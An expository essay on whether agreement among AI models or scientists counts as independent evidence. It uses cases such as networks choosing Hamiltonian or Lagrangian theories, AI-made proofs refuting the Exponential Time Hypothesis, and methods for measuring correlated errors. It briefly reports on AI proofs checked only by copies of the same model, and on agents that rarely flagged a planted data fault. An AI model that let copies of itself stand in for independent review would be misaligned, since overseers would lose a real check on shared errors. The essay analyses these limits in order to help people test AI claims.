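Two programs can predict the same motion from different theories. To find out how often this happens, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained 1,000 small neural networks on the same problems in mechanics. On the easiest problems, more than 90% of the networks arrived at one kind of theory. Most moved to another kind when harder problems were added. These networks are far simpler than AI agents. They don't plan or read, and they learn only by adjusting numbers until their predictions fit the data.

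### Two descriptions of a spring

When a weight on a spring is at a distance *x* from its resting point, the spring pulls it back with an acceleration of −*x*, in units where the weight's mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1. Physicists can derive this acceleration from either of two functions. Both use the kinetic energy, *K* = *v*²/2, where *v* is the weight's velocity, and the spring's potential energy, *U* = *x*²/2.

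The Hamiltonian is the total energy, *H* = *K* + *U*. Under Hamilton's equations, momentum changes at the rate −∂*H*/∂*x*, which is −*x*. The mass is 1, so momentum equals velocity and the acceleration is also −*x*.

The Lagrangian is the difference, *L* = *K* − *U*. Lagrange's equation gives the acceleration as

(∂*L*/∂*x* − *v* ∂²*L*/∂*x*∂*v*) / (∂²*L*/∂*v*²).

For the spring, the numerator is −*x* and the denominator is 1, so the result is the same. Physicists regard the two as formulations of one theory, so a network that switches from one to the other has not replaced a false theory with a true one.

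### A network that can choose its theory

Earlier networks had either Hamilton's or Lagrange's equations built in, but Fu and colleagues wanted to leave the choice open. For each physical system, such as a spring or a pendulum, their program trains a separate small network that turns position and velocity into a single number, *S*. The function the network learns could be a Hamiltonian, a Lagrangian or something else.

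A final layer, shared by all the systems, turns *S* into an acceleration. It starts from four quantities: position, velocity and the two slopes of *S*. It can use each quantity alone or multiply it by one or two of six factors, the three second derivatives of *S* and their inverses. That makes 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms, and the layer learns a weight for each. *S* and these weights together make up the network's theory.

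Training began with the spring. After every 10,000 steps, Fu and colleagues added another system: a pendulum, a body under gravity, a spring whose weight moves at close to the speed of light, and two invented variations on that fast spring. They repeated the training from different random starting values. To classify each theory, they fitted *S* with *c*₁*K* + *c*₂*U*. They counted the theory as Hamiltonian if the two coefficients had the same sign and as Lagrangian if the signs differed.

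The Hamiltonian majority of more than 90% held for the spring and the pendulum. From the gravity problem onward, the networks shifted to the Lagrangian. The share that had been accurate at every stage inevitably fell as systems were added, since a network that failed once could not rejoin that group. But some networks that had failed on an easy system became accurate after training on harder ones as well.

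Someone who had stopped after the pendulum would have seen more than 900 networks in agreement and no sign that most would soon change. Training another thousand networks from different random starts would have produced the same majority. Only a new kind of system could show that the agreement depended on the easy problems.

### What the networks agreed about

Fu and colleagues answer the question in their title with a qualified yes. Part of their evidence comes from 50 networks trained on one system at a time. They recorded how much each of the 172 terms contributed to the predictions and extracted the pattern that explained most of the variation. This pattern was strongly correlated across networks. But their appendix notes that on the four simpler systems the pattern is mainly the true acceleration. The 172 contributions add up to the predicted acceleration, so accurate networks would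 be likely to match on this measure even if their theories differed, and the result shows agreement on the predictions more than on the explanation.

The classification by signs covers only half of the explanation, because it takes account of *S* but not of the weights in the last layer. On the spring, a network gets the right acceleration whether it combines *K* + *U* with the rule −∂*S*/∂*x* or *K* − *U* with the opposite rule. It can even do without *S*, because position is one of the 172 terms and a weight of −1 on it also gives the right acceleration. One network that Fu and colleagues examined relied mostly on terms of this kind, all multiples of *x*. The spring data therefore did little to favor a Hamiltonian, and the majority probably resulted in large part from what the networks had in common, such as their design and the way training penalized unnecessary terms.

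Classifying networks only by the signs of their coefficients also exaggerates small differences. A network with coefficients of 1 and 0.05 counts as Hamiltonian and one with 1 and −0.05 as Lagrangian, although their functions are almost identical. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the theories lie near this boundary.

### Why the Lagrangian won

The data gave each network positions and velocities, but Hamilton's equations need momentum. For the fast spring, velocity and momentum are no longer interchangeable. With the speed of light set to 1, the true acceleration is −*x*(1 − *v*²)^(3/2), while Hamilton's equation still gives −*x*, the rate at which momentum changes. At 60% of the speed of light, the true acceleration is about half that rate. Lagrange's equation works with velocity directly, and its denominator supplies the missing factor. Fu and colleagues concede that their choice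 of coordinates prevents the Hamiltonian from fitting well, so they call the shift "not extremely surprising".

That explanation is incomplete, because the shift began with the gravity problem. In that problem, kinetic energy has its ordinary form, velocity still equals momentum, and the Hamiltonian works as well as it did for the pendulum. Something else about the training must have contributed, possibly the order of the systems, since starting with the harder ones changed which terms the networks relied on.

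The one-dimensional problems also allowed descriptions other than the Lagrangian, although Fu and colleagues conclude that the 172 terms seem to allow no third description of mechanics. *S* can be any function, and *S* = ½*x*²(1 − *v*²)^(3/2), which is neither the energy nor a Lagrangian, gives exactly the right acceleration for the fast spring under the simple rule −∂*S*/∂*x*. A suitable function exists for any system that moves in one dimension.

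| Function *S* | Rule for the acceleration | Ordinary spring | Fast spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −∂*S*/∂*x* | Right | Wrong |
| Lagrangian | Lagrange's equation | Right | Right |
| Any function | −*x* | Right | Wrong |
| Function chosen to fit | −∂*S*/∂*x* | Right | Right |

The double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, is a better test. It has two angles, and in general no single function has slopes that match both accelerations. Fu and colleagues measured how well the terms used by accurate networks could reproduce the terms in each theory, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The Lagrangian scored 0.97 and the Hamiltonian 0.73, whereas both scored above 0.999 on the fast spring. The comparison somewhat favors the Lagrangian, because it has two terms to fit with adjustable weights and the Hamiltonian has only one. But randomly chosen pairs of terms usually failed, so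 the extra freedom does not explain the whole result. The networks learned something close to Lagrange's equation, but in a setting that made it by far the easiest accurate theory to find.

All the networks in the main experiment had the same architecture, data and training schedule, and differed only in their random starting values. Their agreement is therefore like agreement among copies of one base model. Fu and colleagues tried other architectures, but training was much less stable with them.

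### Theories that fit the same data

The networks' early agreement illustrates what philosophers call underdetermination, which means that the available evidence may not be enough to determine what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2. The person could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, or several other combinations. If a hundred people who see the total all say "two oranges and six apples", their agreement shows that they guess in the same way. Learning that the person bought eight pieces of fruit would determine the answer.

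Competing scientific theories often differ only in cases nobody has tested yet. At a tenth of the speed of light, the ordinary formula for the spring is off by 1.5%, so measurements of slow weights would have to be fairly precise to reveal the error. Measuring a fast weight reveals it immediately, and so passes Schupbach's test for useful new evidence.

The problem remains even when predictions are very accurate. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its output. Under Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance.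 The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), did not include distance. For a model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

A single design choice can determine which theory a network learns. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) varied how many past positions a transformer could use to predict a planet's next one. With 100 positions, they could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, and the gravitational force less well. With two positions, they could read the force better than the shape. The first network's internal representation resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, while the second's resembles Newton's explanation of them by a force.

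The network with 100 positions also predicted more accurately, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have kept the ellipses. But if a second planet pulls the first one off course, an ellipse no longer helps, while a theory of forces still works once the second pull is added. A thousand networks might well have agreed on ellipses if they all had the longer memory, or on forces if they all had the shorter one. Liu and colleagues' method can find only quantities that the researchers already know to look for.

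### Do capable networks come to represent the world alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a common statistical model of reality. A network's representation of a picture or a sentence is the list of numbers that the input produces inside the network. On this view, pictures and texts are projections of the same world, and larger models with more varied training come closer to representing that world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. If the hypothesis is right, reality causes the networks to agree, as molecules caused Perrin's methods to agree, but shared training data could also be the cause.

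Huh and colleagues compared networks by their nearest neighbors. They took 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia and, for each pair, found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. They used the overlap between the two lists to measure how alike the networks' representations were. Stronger language models had more overlap with vision networks.

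Some of the apparent evidence for convergence was an effect of network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide networks can look similar by chance, and that deep ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated these effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures, which destroys any real relationship, and corrected the scores. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of neighbors. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

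*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the neighbors agree only roughly. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. Among millions, a vision network can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. With 15 million pictures, the overlap between vision networks and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision networks, or of language models, still overlapped by 35–62% in the larger collections. The overlap between pictures and text held steady only when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, to about 1% of it. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continues on two older measures of language ability.

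The latest reply to Gröger and colleagues, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), finds more convergence than they did. It connects all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that two representations have in common. This measures structure across the whole collection, and it still showed convergence after the correction for size. When the lengths of the links also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend with ability flattened. So capable networks seem to agree roughly on which items are related, but differ on how closely. These results do not show whether the agreement on links would hold up among millions of items, where the agreement on neighbors did not.

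Even a perfect match between networks' representations would not show that those representations are correct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds no good reason to treat their alignment as convergence on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations.

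Models of matter offer a more direct test, because researchers can check their predictions against calculated energies. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the more accurately a model predicted energies, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. Poor models differed from the best one and from each other. This is the pattern to expect if good models become similar because they are approaching the truth.

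The pattern reversed on large molecules unlike anything most of the models had trained on. Nearly all the models predicted energies badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and left out the same features. Someone with only the representations, and no energies to check, could have taken this for the strongest agreement in the study.

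## The same discovery made twice: gene transfer, cryptography and complexity theory

Researchers often make the same important discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries and inventions, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the norm in science. In his view, many results have only one discoverer because everyone else stopped working on the problem once the answer was published.

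A multiple discovery may mean that anyone with the knowledge and instruments of the time could have solved the problem, or that the discoverers drew on the same source. Both explanations fit Darwin and Wallace. Each had studied wildlife on remote islands, and each credited Thomas Malthus's essay on population with suggesting the struggle for existence. If Malthus had misled one of them, he would probably have misled the other. Biologists accept natural selection because of the evidence they have gathered since, and they would accept it even if only Darwin had proposed it.

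Lists of multiple discoveries also make convergence look more reliable than it is. Historians compile these lists mostly from results that held up, so the lists leave out shared errors, such as when several laboratories counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46.

### Borrowed tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail latches onto a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Phages have their own parasites, small genetic elements that use a phage's machinery to spread.

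O'Hare, in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, describes a family of these parasites called cf-PICIs, which a team at Imperial College London discovered in 2023. They build their own heads but no tails, and a head without a tail cannot infect anything. cf-PICIs live in more than 200 species of bacteria, and some carry genes for antibiotic resistance. The team's later experiments showed that they spread so widely because their heads can attach to tails from unrelated phages, and each kind of tail gives them access to different bacteria.

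Before publishing this, the researchers put the question to Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that all run on Google's Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticize them, and others rank them in a tournament. After two days, the top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from diverse phages to reach more hosts. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says that the system reached this answer independently, "with only minimal background information". José Penadés, a leader of the Imperial team and a co-author of that paper, told the BBC in 2025 that he had asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

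New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system did have the team's 2023 paper, whose title already stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The researchers had assumed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist therefore had to take one further step, and it may have done so by overlooking this assumption, which had held the researchers back. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. Combining those bits was useful, but a system that starts from a paper about stolen tails is likely to propose them as the answer whether or not they are correct.

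Such an agreement adds little. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Co-Scientist, after reading the 2023 paper, would rank this hypothesis first 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. A first-place ranking then multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 1.5. A biologist who had given the hypothesis a 30% chance should raise that to 39%, which might be enough to justify an experiment. If the experiment has already raised the probability to 99%, the same answer raises it to 99.3%.

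Co-Scientist's other proposals show why the experiment was necessary. Experts chose five of the existing drugs it suggested for a form of leukemia, and three inhibited the cancer cells. From a second list, limited to drugs with no earlier evidence that they worked against the disease, they chose three, and one had a clear effect. For liver fibrosis they chose three targets, and drugs against two of them worked in lab-grown miniature livers. So 6 of the 11 ideas passed a first test, although experts had found all 11 convincing enough to try. The tournament could not have replaced these tests, because the agents that ranked the ideas ran on the same model as the agents that proposed them.

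### Two proofs, three hours apart

In the gene-transfer case, a laboratory found the answer before the AI did. In July 2026, two groups used the same new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, on an open problem in cryptography and submitted their papers three hours apart.

The problem is unclonable encryption, which aims to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two parts that both reveal the message once the key is known. Anyone can copy an ordinary encrypted file and give the copy to a friend, and if the key later leaks, both can read the message. Nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so a message encrypted in one might be protected. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under additional assumptions. Each of the two new papers presents an efficient scheme that needs no such assumptions.

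Hall (2026), in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, traces the coincidence to a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month, where Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard a speaker pose the question. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years before. This time he had the model work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth, of UC Santa Barbara, ran the model inside a UCLA system that helps AI models pursue and criticize possible solutions. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas.

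The two groups worked on the same question with the same base model but used the model differently. This overlap is enough to explain the timing. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it. Many other researchers could have done the same that month.

Two proofs from one model are a weak safeguard against error, because the model may find the same false step persuasive both times, especially if both proofs rest on the same idea. The error rate of AI-written proofs is roughly known. In October 2026 OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems. A few days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and that 14 more had needed repairs, a combined rate of about 5%.

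Suppose each cryptography proof has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. If errors were independent, both proofs would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If errors had a correlation of 0.8, both would be wrong 4% of the time, so the second proof would reduce the risk only from 5% to 4%. An expert who checked just one of the proofs and caught four out of five errors would reduce the risk to about 1%.

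### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, the rival laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999.

The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Imagine *n* switches and a list of rules, each about three switches or fewer. One rule might be satisfied if switch 4 is on, switch 7 is off or switch 9 is on. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, but some algorithms are faster. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions one from 1985 whose running time grows as 1.618ⁿ, or about 2^(0.69*n*). Later algorithms reduced the 0.69 further. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can reduce it below some fixed number greater than zero.

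OpenAI's model found an algorithm with no such lower limit. Apart from a much smaller factor, its running time is

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √log *n*),

where *C* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* falls toward zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually drops below any fixed share of *n*. It falls very slowly, from 0.71 at a million switches to 0.36 at 10¹⁰⁰ and 0.16 at 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

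*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method, starting with a way to count the settings that obey every rule. Each setting gets a score of 1 for every rule it obeys and 0 for every rule it breaks. The scores for each setting are multiplied together, and the products are added up over all settings. This is still slow, but it would be much faster if the switches fell into separate teams, with no rule mentioning switches from more than one team. If 100 switches formed two such teams of 50, a computer could count each team's settings separately and multiply the two counts, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

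Hard problems do not split in this way, so the algorithm gradually changes the rules until they do. Dias and Lima use an example with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. The algorithm replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. The total then follows a straight line, 5 − 2*T*. At *T* = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the problem splits and the total is easily calculated as 3 × 1 = 3. Anyone who also knows that the line has a slope of −2 can follow it back to *T* = 0 and find the answer, 5. In large problems, the line becomes a curve that the algorithm has to reconstruct from several such points.

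Anthropic's proof resembles OpenAI's in at least two ways. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) reports that both algorithms count all the solutions, which is more than the hypothesis required. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both papers give the same running time, down to the log log *n* and the square root. A match this unusual is unlikely to be chance. Both models could have learned the same techniques from the same published papers, and the running time could be a natural limit of those techniques. The match is a reason to suspect that the two routes were related, although different methods can lead to the same formula.

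Novaknown reports that both models found their algorithms on 16 October, and Anthropic says that its model had no human help. The shared date is less surprising than it looks, because laboratories now give their models long lists of open problems. OpenAI's October release came from a list of about 4,000 problems. If two laboratories both solved the same 30 problems at random times within the same 60 days, there would be a 40% chance that they solved at least one of them on the same day.

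### What Lean certifies

Running the algorithm could not show that it is faster, so the case for the result rests entirely on proof. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and rules, far more than any computer could store.

Both laboratories had their proofs checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from what is already proved. Human readers are less thorough and can miss errors that Lean would reject. A serious error in the proof for László Babai's fast algorithm for comparing networks went unnoticed for 14 months, until Harald Helfgott found it and Babai repaired the proof.

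However, Lean certifies only the theorem in the file, which may not be the theorem in the paper. If a file defined a "step" of computation so loosely that a computer could try every setting of the variables in one step, Lean would correctly certify a very fast algorithm for 3-SAT. That result would have no bearing on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Someone has to compare the file's definitions with the paper's.

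| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the Lean proof covers | A slightly slower algorithm than the paper's | The paper's main theorem |
| Who compared the formal statement with the intended claim | Szeider | AI models |
| Who connected the proof to a standard model of a computer | Outside researchers | Outside researchers |

The slower algorithm still disproves the hypothesis, since the exponent gains only another factor of log log *n*. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, read OpenAI's formal statement within a day of the announcement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result for this slower algorithm. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models wrote its Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models also compared it with the printed version. The base model's misunderstanding of the hypothesis, if there were one, could survive all these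 steps.

Both laboratories' proofs had the same gap. Each measured running time on a theoretical machine and did not formally connect that machine to a standard one. A second proof could have helped here, because teams that write their own definitions may not make the same mistake, but these two did. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reports that outside researchers filled in the missing step in early November. One of them, Carlos Toledo, used Claude agents to write it. Alkan also notes that people must still judge by reading whether the Lean definition matches the textbook one. The fact that both proofs had the gap did not show that it was harmless. Someone had to notice the gap to close it, and one proof would have been enough for that.

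Novaknown complained in late November that no person had confirmed either proof. This matters less for the individual steps, which volunteers had also run through independent checking programs, than for the definitions, though Novaknown overlooked Szeider's reading. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organizing a public examination of the result, and their remaining work includes comparing the definitions with the textbook.

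### Shorter proofs of the same result

People can also check the conclusion by proving it again. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Kintali's is a simplified version of OpenAI's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas for their constructions were their own but that they used ChatGPT extensively.

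These proofs count for little as separate discoveries, since their authors already knew that the hypothesis was false and could read how OpenAI had shown it. They are still valuable because far more people can follow 18 elementary pages than OpenAI's original, and a valid proof remains valid wherever its author got the idea. By contrast, a second report on the same memo or database carries over any error in its source, and even the most careful reader of the report cannot remove it.

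Number theorists have been simplifying another of OpenAI's results in the same way. It shows that Landau–Siegel zeros, which are certain exceptions to the expected behavior of prime numbers, do not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and says that "no human originality is claimed". Others shortened Green's version with the help of Astra and Claude, and one got it down to three pages. Most of these papers share one evidence root for the idea, so counting each as a separate confirmation would overstate the support for it. The simplifications have made it easier for a mathematician to check.

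The same distinction applies to the Exponential Time Hypothesis when researchers still believed it. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version. None claimed to have tested it, and their reasoning from it remains valid, but so many papers could easily be mistaken for evidence that it was true. The evidence was mainly that nobody had found a fast enough algorithm, and all the papers relied on that same fact. Impagliazzo himself called the refutation a shock and said that most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to be refuted first.

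Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of the old arguments still work under a weaker assumption, that 3-SAT has no algorithm that runs in time 2^(*n*^*c*) for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are far too slow to refute this assumption.

### Within reach, or passed along?

A second discovery may show how hard a result was to find, even when it adds little evidence that the result is true. Two models found subexponential algorithms in the same month, after 27 years in which no person had found one. This suggests that the ingredients were already in the literature and that models had recently become able to combine them. Cook's list of the ingredients in Kintali's version begins with sparsification, a standard technique that splits a problem into many problems with fewer rules. The cryptography proofs suggest something similar,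 since Ragavan had failed to solve the problem without the new model. Merton described potential discoverers who stop working on a problem once they see the answer in print, and their counterparts may now be models that nobody has yet asked to solve it.

That inference depends on whether the second discoverer worked independently. If an idea passed from one group to the other, there was only one discovery, and it is weaker evidence about who else could have made it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were already trading rumors about where the proof had come from, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

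In *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says it never saw that work, and that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive AI help, that infinite speeds can arise without any outside force.

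The dispute matters for deciding who deserves credit and whether anyone could have found the method by then. It has no bearing on whether the equations can behave this way, because a computer can check each proof regardless of where it came from. Dated records of prompts and intermediate results would help settle such disputes, but OpenAI included its prompts with only ten of the hundreds of preprints it released in October.

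## How to test whether agreement is corroboration

Records of prompts and intermediate results can settle who deserves credit, and they are also the easiest way to find out whether several reports rest on the same evidence.

### Tracing reports to their sources

Bara proved that reports alone are not enough to tell whether they are copies. With a record of each report's sources, an investigator can count the original sources of evidence instead of the agents. Five reports that trace back to one dataset count as one source, because they are at best five readings of the same data.

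The method is better at finding overlap than at proving independence. Bara points out that two datasets can sample the same population, two sensors can pick up the same environmental noise, and two documents can draw on a source that nobody recorded. People who gain from looking independent may falsify the record. Others may be unable to publish it. For example, a company may want to show that its data do not overlap with a rival's without revealing either set.

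### Measuring shared mistakes

Questions with known answers show how often agents are wrong together. For each of nine AI judges, Kohli wrote down a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, then calculated the correlation between each pair of lists. The average over the 36 pairs was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The calculation also shows when to stop adding judges. Five judges gave an effective number of 1.96 on average, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

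The result applies only to questions like those in the test, which may include nothing close to an open research problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and concluded that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions. In a smaller check, models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

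### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues developed a way to detect some shared errors when nobody knows the right answers. They study false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models have different error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula for two equally accurate models becomes

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Here ρ is again the correlation between the two models' errors. False agreement cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors give 0.5% false agreement and complete overlap gives 5%, so the false agreement rate can vary tenfold even when both error rates are known.

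To narrow this down without labels, the method uses pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72." Each model judges each claim separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and an observer can see this without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement must be at least that common.

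Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor on false agreement is 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are consistent, so they look the same as correct ones. There is also no useful upper limit without labels, because the models could be wrong about every claim they agree on.

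Gorbett and colleagues tested the floor on four datasets. It caught between 71% and 98% of the false agreement in the models' direct yes-or-no answers. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to almost anything, and correcting for that lowered the range to 30–78%. The floor did worse with probes of the models' internal activity, catching only 5–39% of their false agreement on three of the datasets. The probes had been trained on both claims in each pair and seldom gave contradictory answers. A floor near zero may therefore mean only that the models make their mistakes consistently.

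The floor measures how common shared errors are but does not identify the ones without contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues prioritized agreed claims for review by ranking them on the less certain probe's uncertainty. In the top tenth, 23% of the claims were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. A classifier trained to find false agreement did well on familiar data with one kind of probe but sometimes did worse than chance on new datasets.

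The guarantee requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true. "Moisture raises the failure rate" and "moisture does not raise the failure rate" form a valid pair, but "moisture causes the failures" and "overheating causes the failures" do not, since both or neither could be true. The experiments used short, ready-made claims and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offered it. Agents that write long reports may contradict themselves less often, which would lower the floor without making the reports more accurate.

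### Planting a fault

Investigators can also put a known mistake into the data or the report and see which agents find it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI auditors in which each case contains 25 corrupted claims of eight types. A program compares the claims an auditor flags with the list of corrupted ones, so no AI model has to judge the answers.

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on research questions for which an altered dataset was available online. The agents flagged the alteration in 6% of 450 runs. In a further experiment, a prompt to act as a rigorous scientist raised the rate to 31%, and adding a five-part audit of the data's origins raised it to 77%. With the audit, no run passed on the false finding without a warning. The most useful clues were conflicts with related datasets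 and simple anomalies such as impossible values.

Such rates show how much reassurance to take when agents report no faults. Suppose a dataset has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and the agents never raise false alarms. If they catch 6% of faults, a report of no faults lowers that chance only to 9.5%. If they catch 77%, it lowers it to 2.5%. But planted faults test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. The agents in the audit were also told to watch for tampering, and they may be worse at noticing an honest mistake, such as the missing ions in Kim's methane experiment.

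A useful variation is to remove a real effect. If researchers shuffle the readings that supposedly explain a result, agents should stop giving that explanation. Agents that still give it are not getting it from the data. A positive control instead checks whether a system responds when there is something to find, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* explains.

### Changing one layer at a time

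Researchers can find out which shared layer an agreement depends on by replacing one layer (the data, tool, base model or instructions) and keeping the other three the same. If the conclusion changes, it depended on the replaced layer. If the conclusion stays the same, explanations that attribute the agreement to that layer become less likely, which is how Schupbach says a new method should work.

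Bertran and colleagues ran all 60 combinations of their datasets, models and prompts many times. This let them attribute shifts in the conclusions to the prompt or the model, which is difficult in studies of human analysts, whose beliefs and skills are hard to separate. Gao and Xiao replaced Claude with OpenAI's models and found that one disagreement remained, so it was not specific to one developer's models. The new agents estimated that a measure of trading costs had grown by 6.0% a year when they counted all trades equally and by 2.3% when they gave larger trades more weight.

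Changing one layer at a time can miss an error that two layers each produce. Suppose a faulty sensor and a bias in the base model both lead an investigation to wrongly identify moisture as the cause. Replacing only the sensor leaves the bias, and replacing only the model leaves the faulty readings, so the investigation reaches the same wrong conclusion each time. Only replacing both together would reveal the error. With two options for each of four layers, testing every combination takes 16 set-ups, while changing one layer at a time takes five, including the original.

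### Sealing the first reports

If each agent records its conclusion before reading anyone else's, later readers can tell how much of the final agreement came from copying. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of communicating agents with the same agents working alone. The groups ended with less variety of opinion in 98 of 108 runs. The agents working alone also lost 44% of their variety, so without that comparison, communication would have seemed to cause more of the loss than it did. Three prompting strategies meant to preserve differences mostly delayed the groups' loss of variety by about one round.

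Sealing cannot undo what agents shared at the start, such as the Athanor agents' preference for one dataset.

Sealing also protects dissent, which debate can suppress. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but those that faced an incorrect majority often failed to correct it. Overturning a wrong consensus improved the group's accuracy more than any other change of opinion. *Debate or Vote* (2025) explains mathematically why the gain from debate may be small. In its model, debate corrects some beliefs and corrupts others, and the effects cancel out on average. Nearly all of the improvement over a single agent comes from the majority vote.

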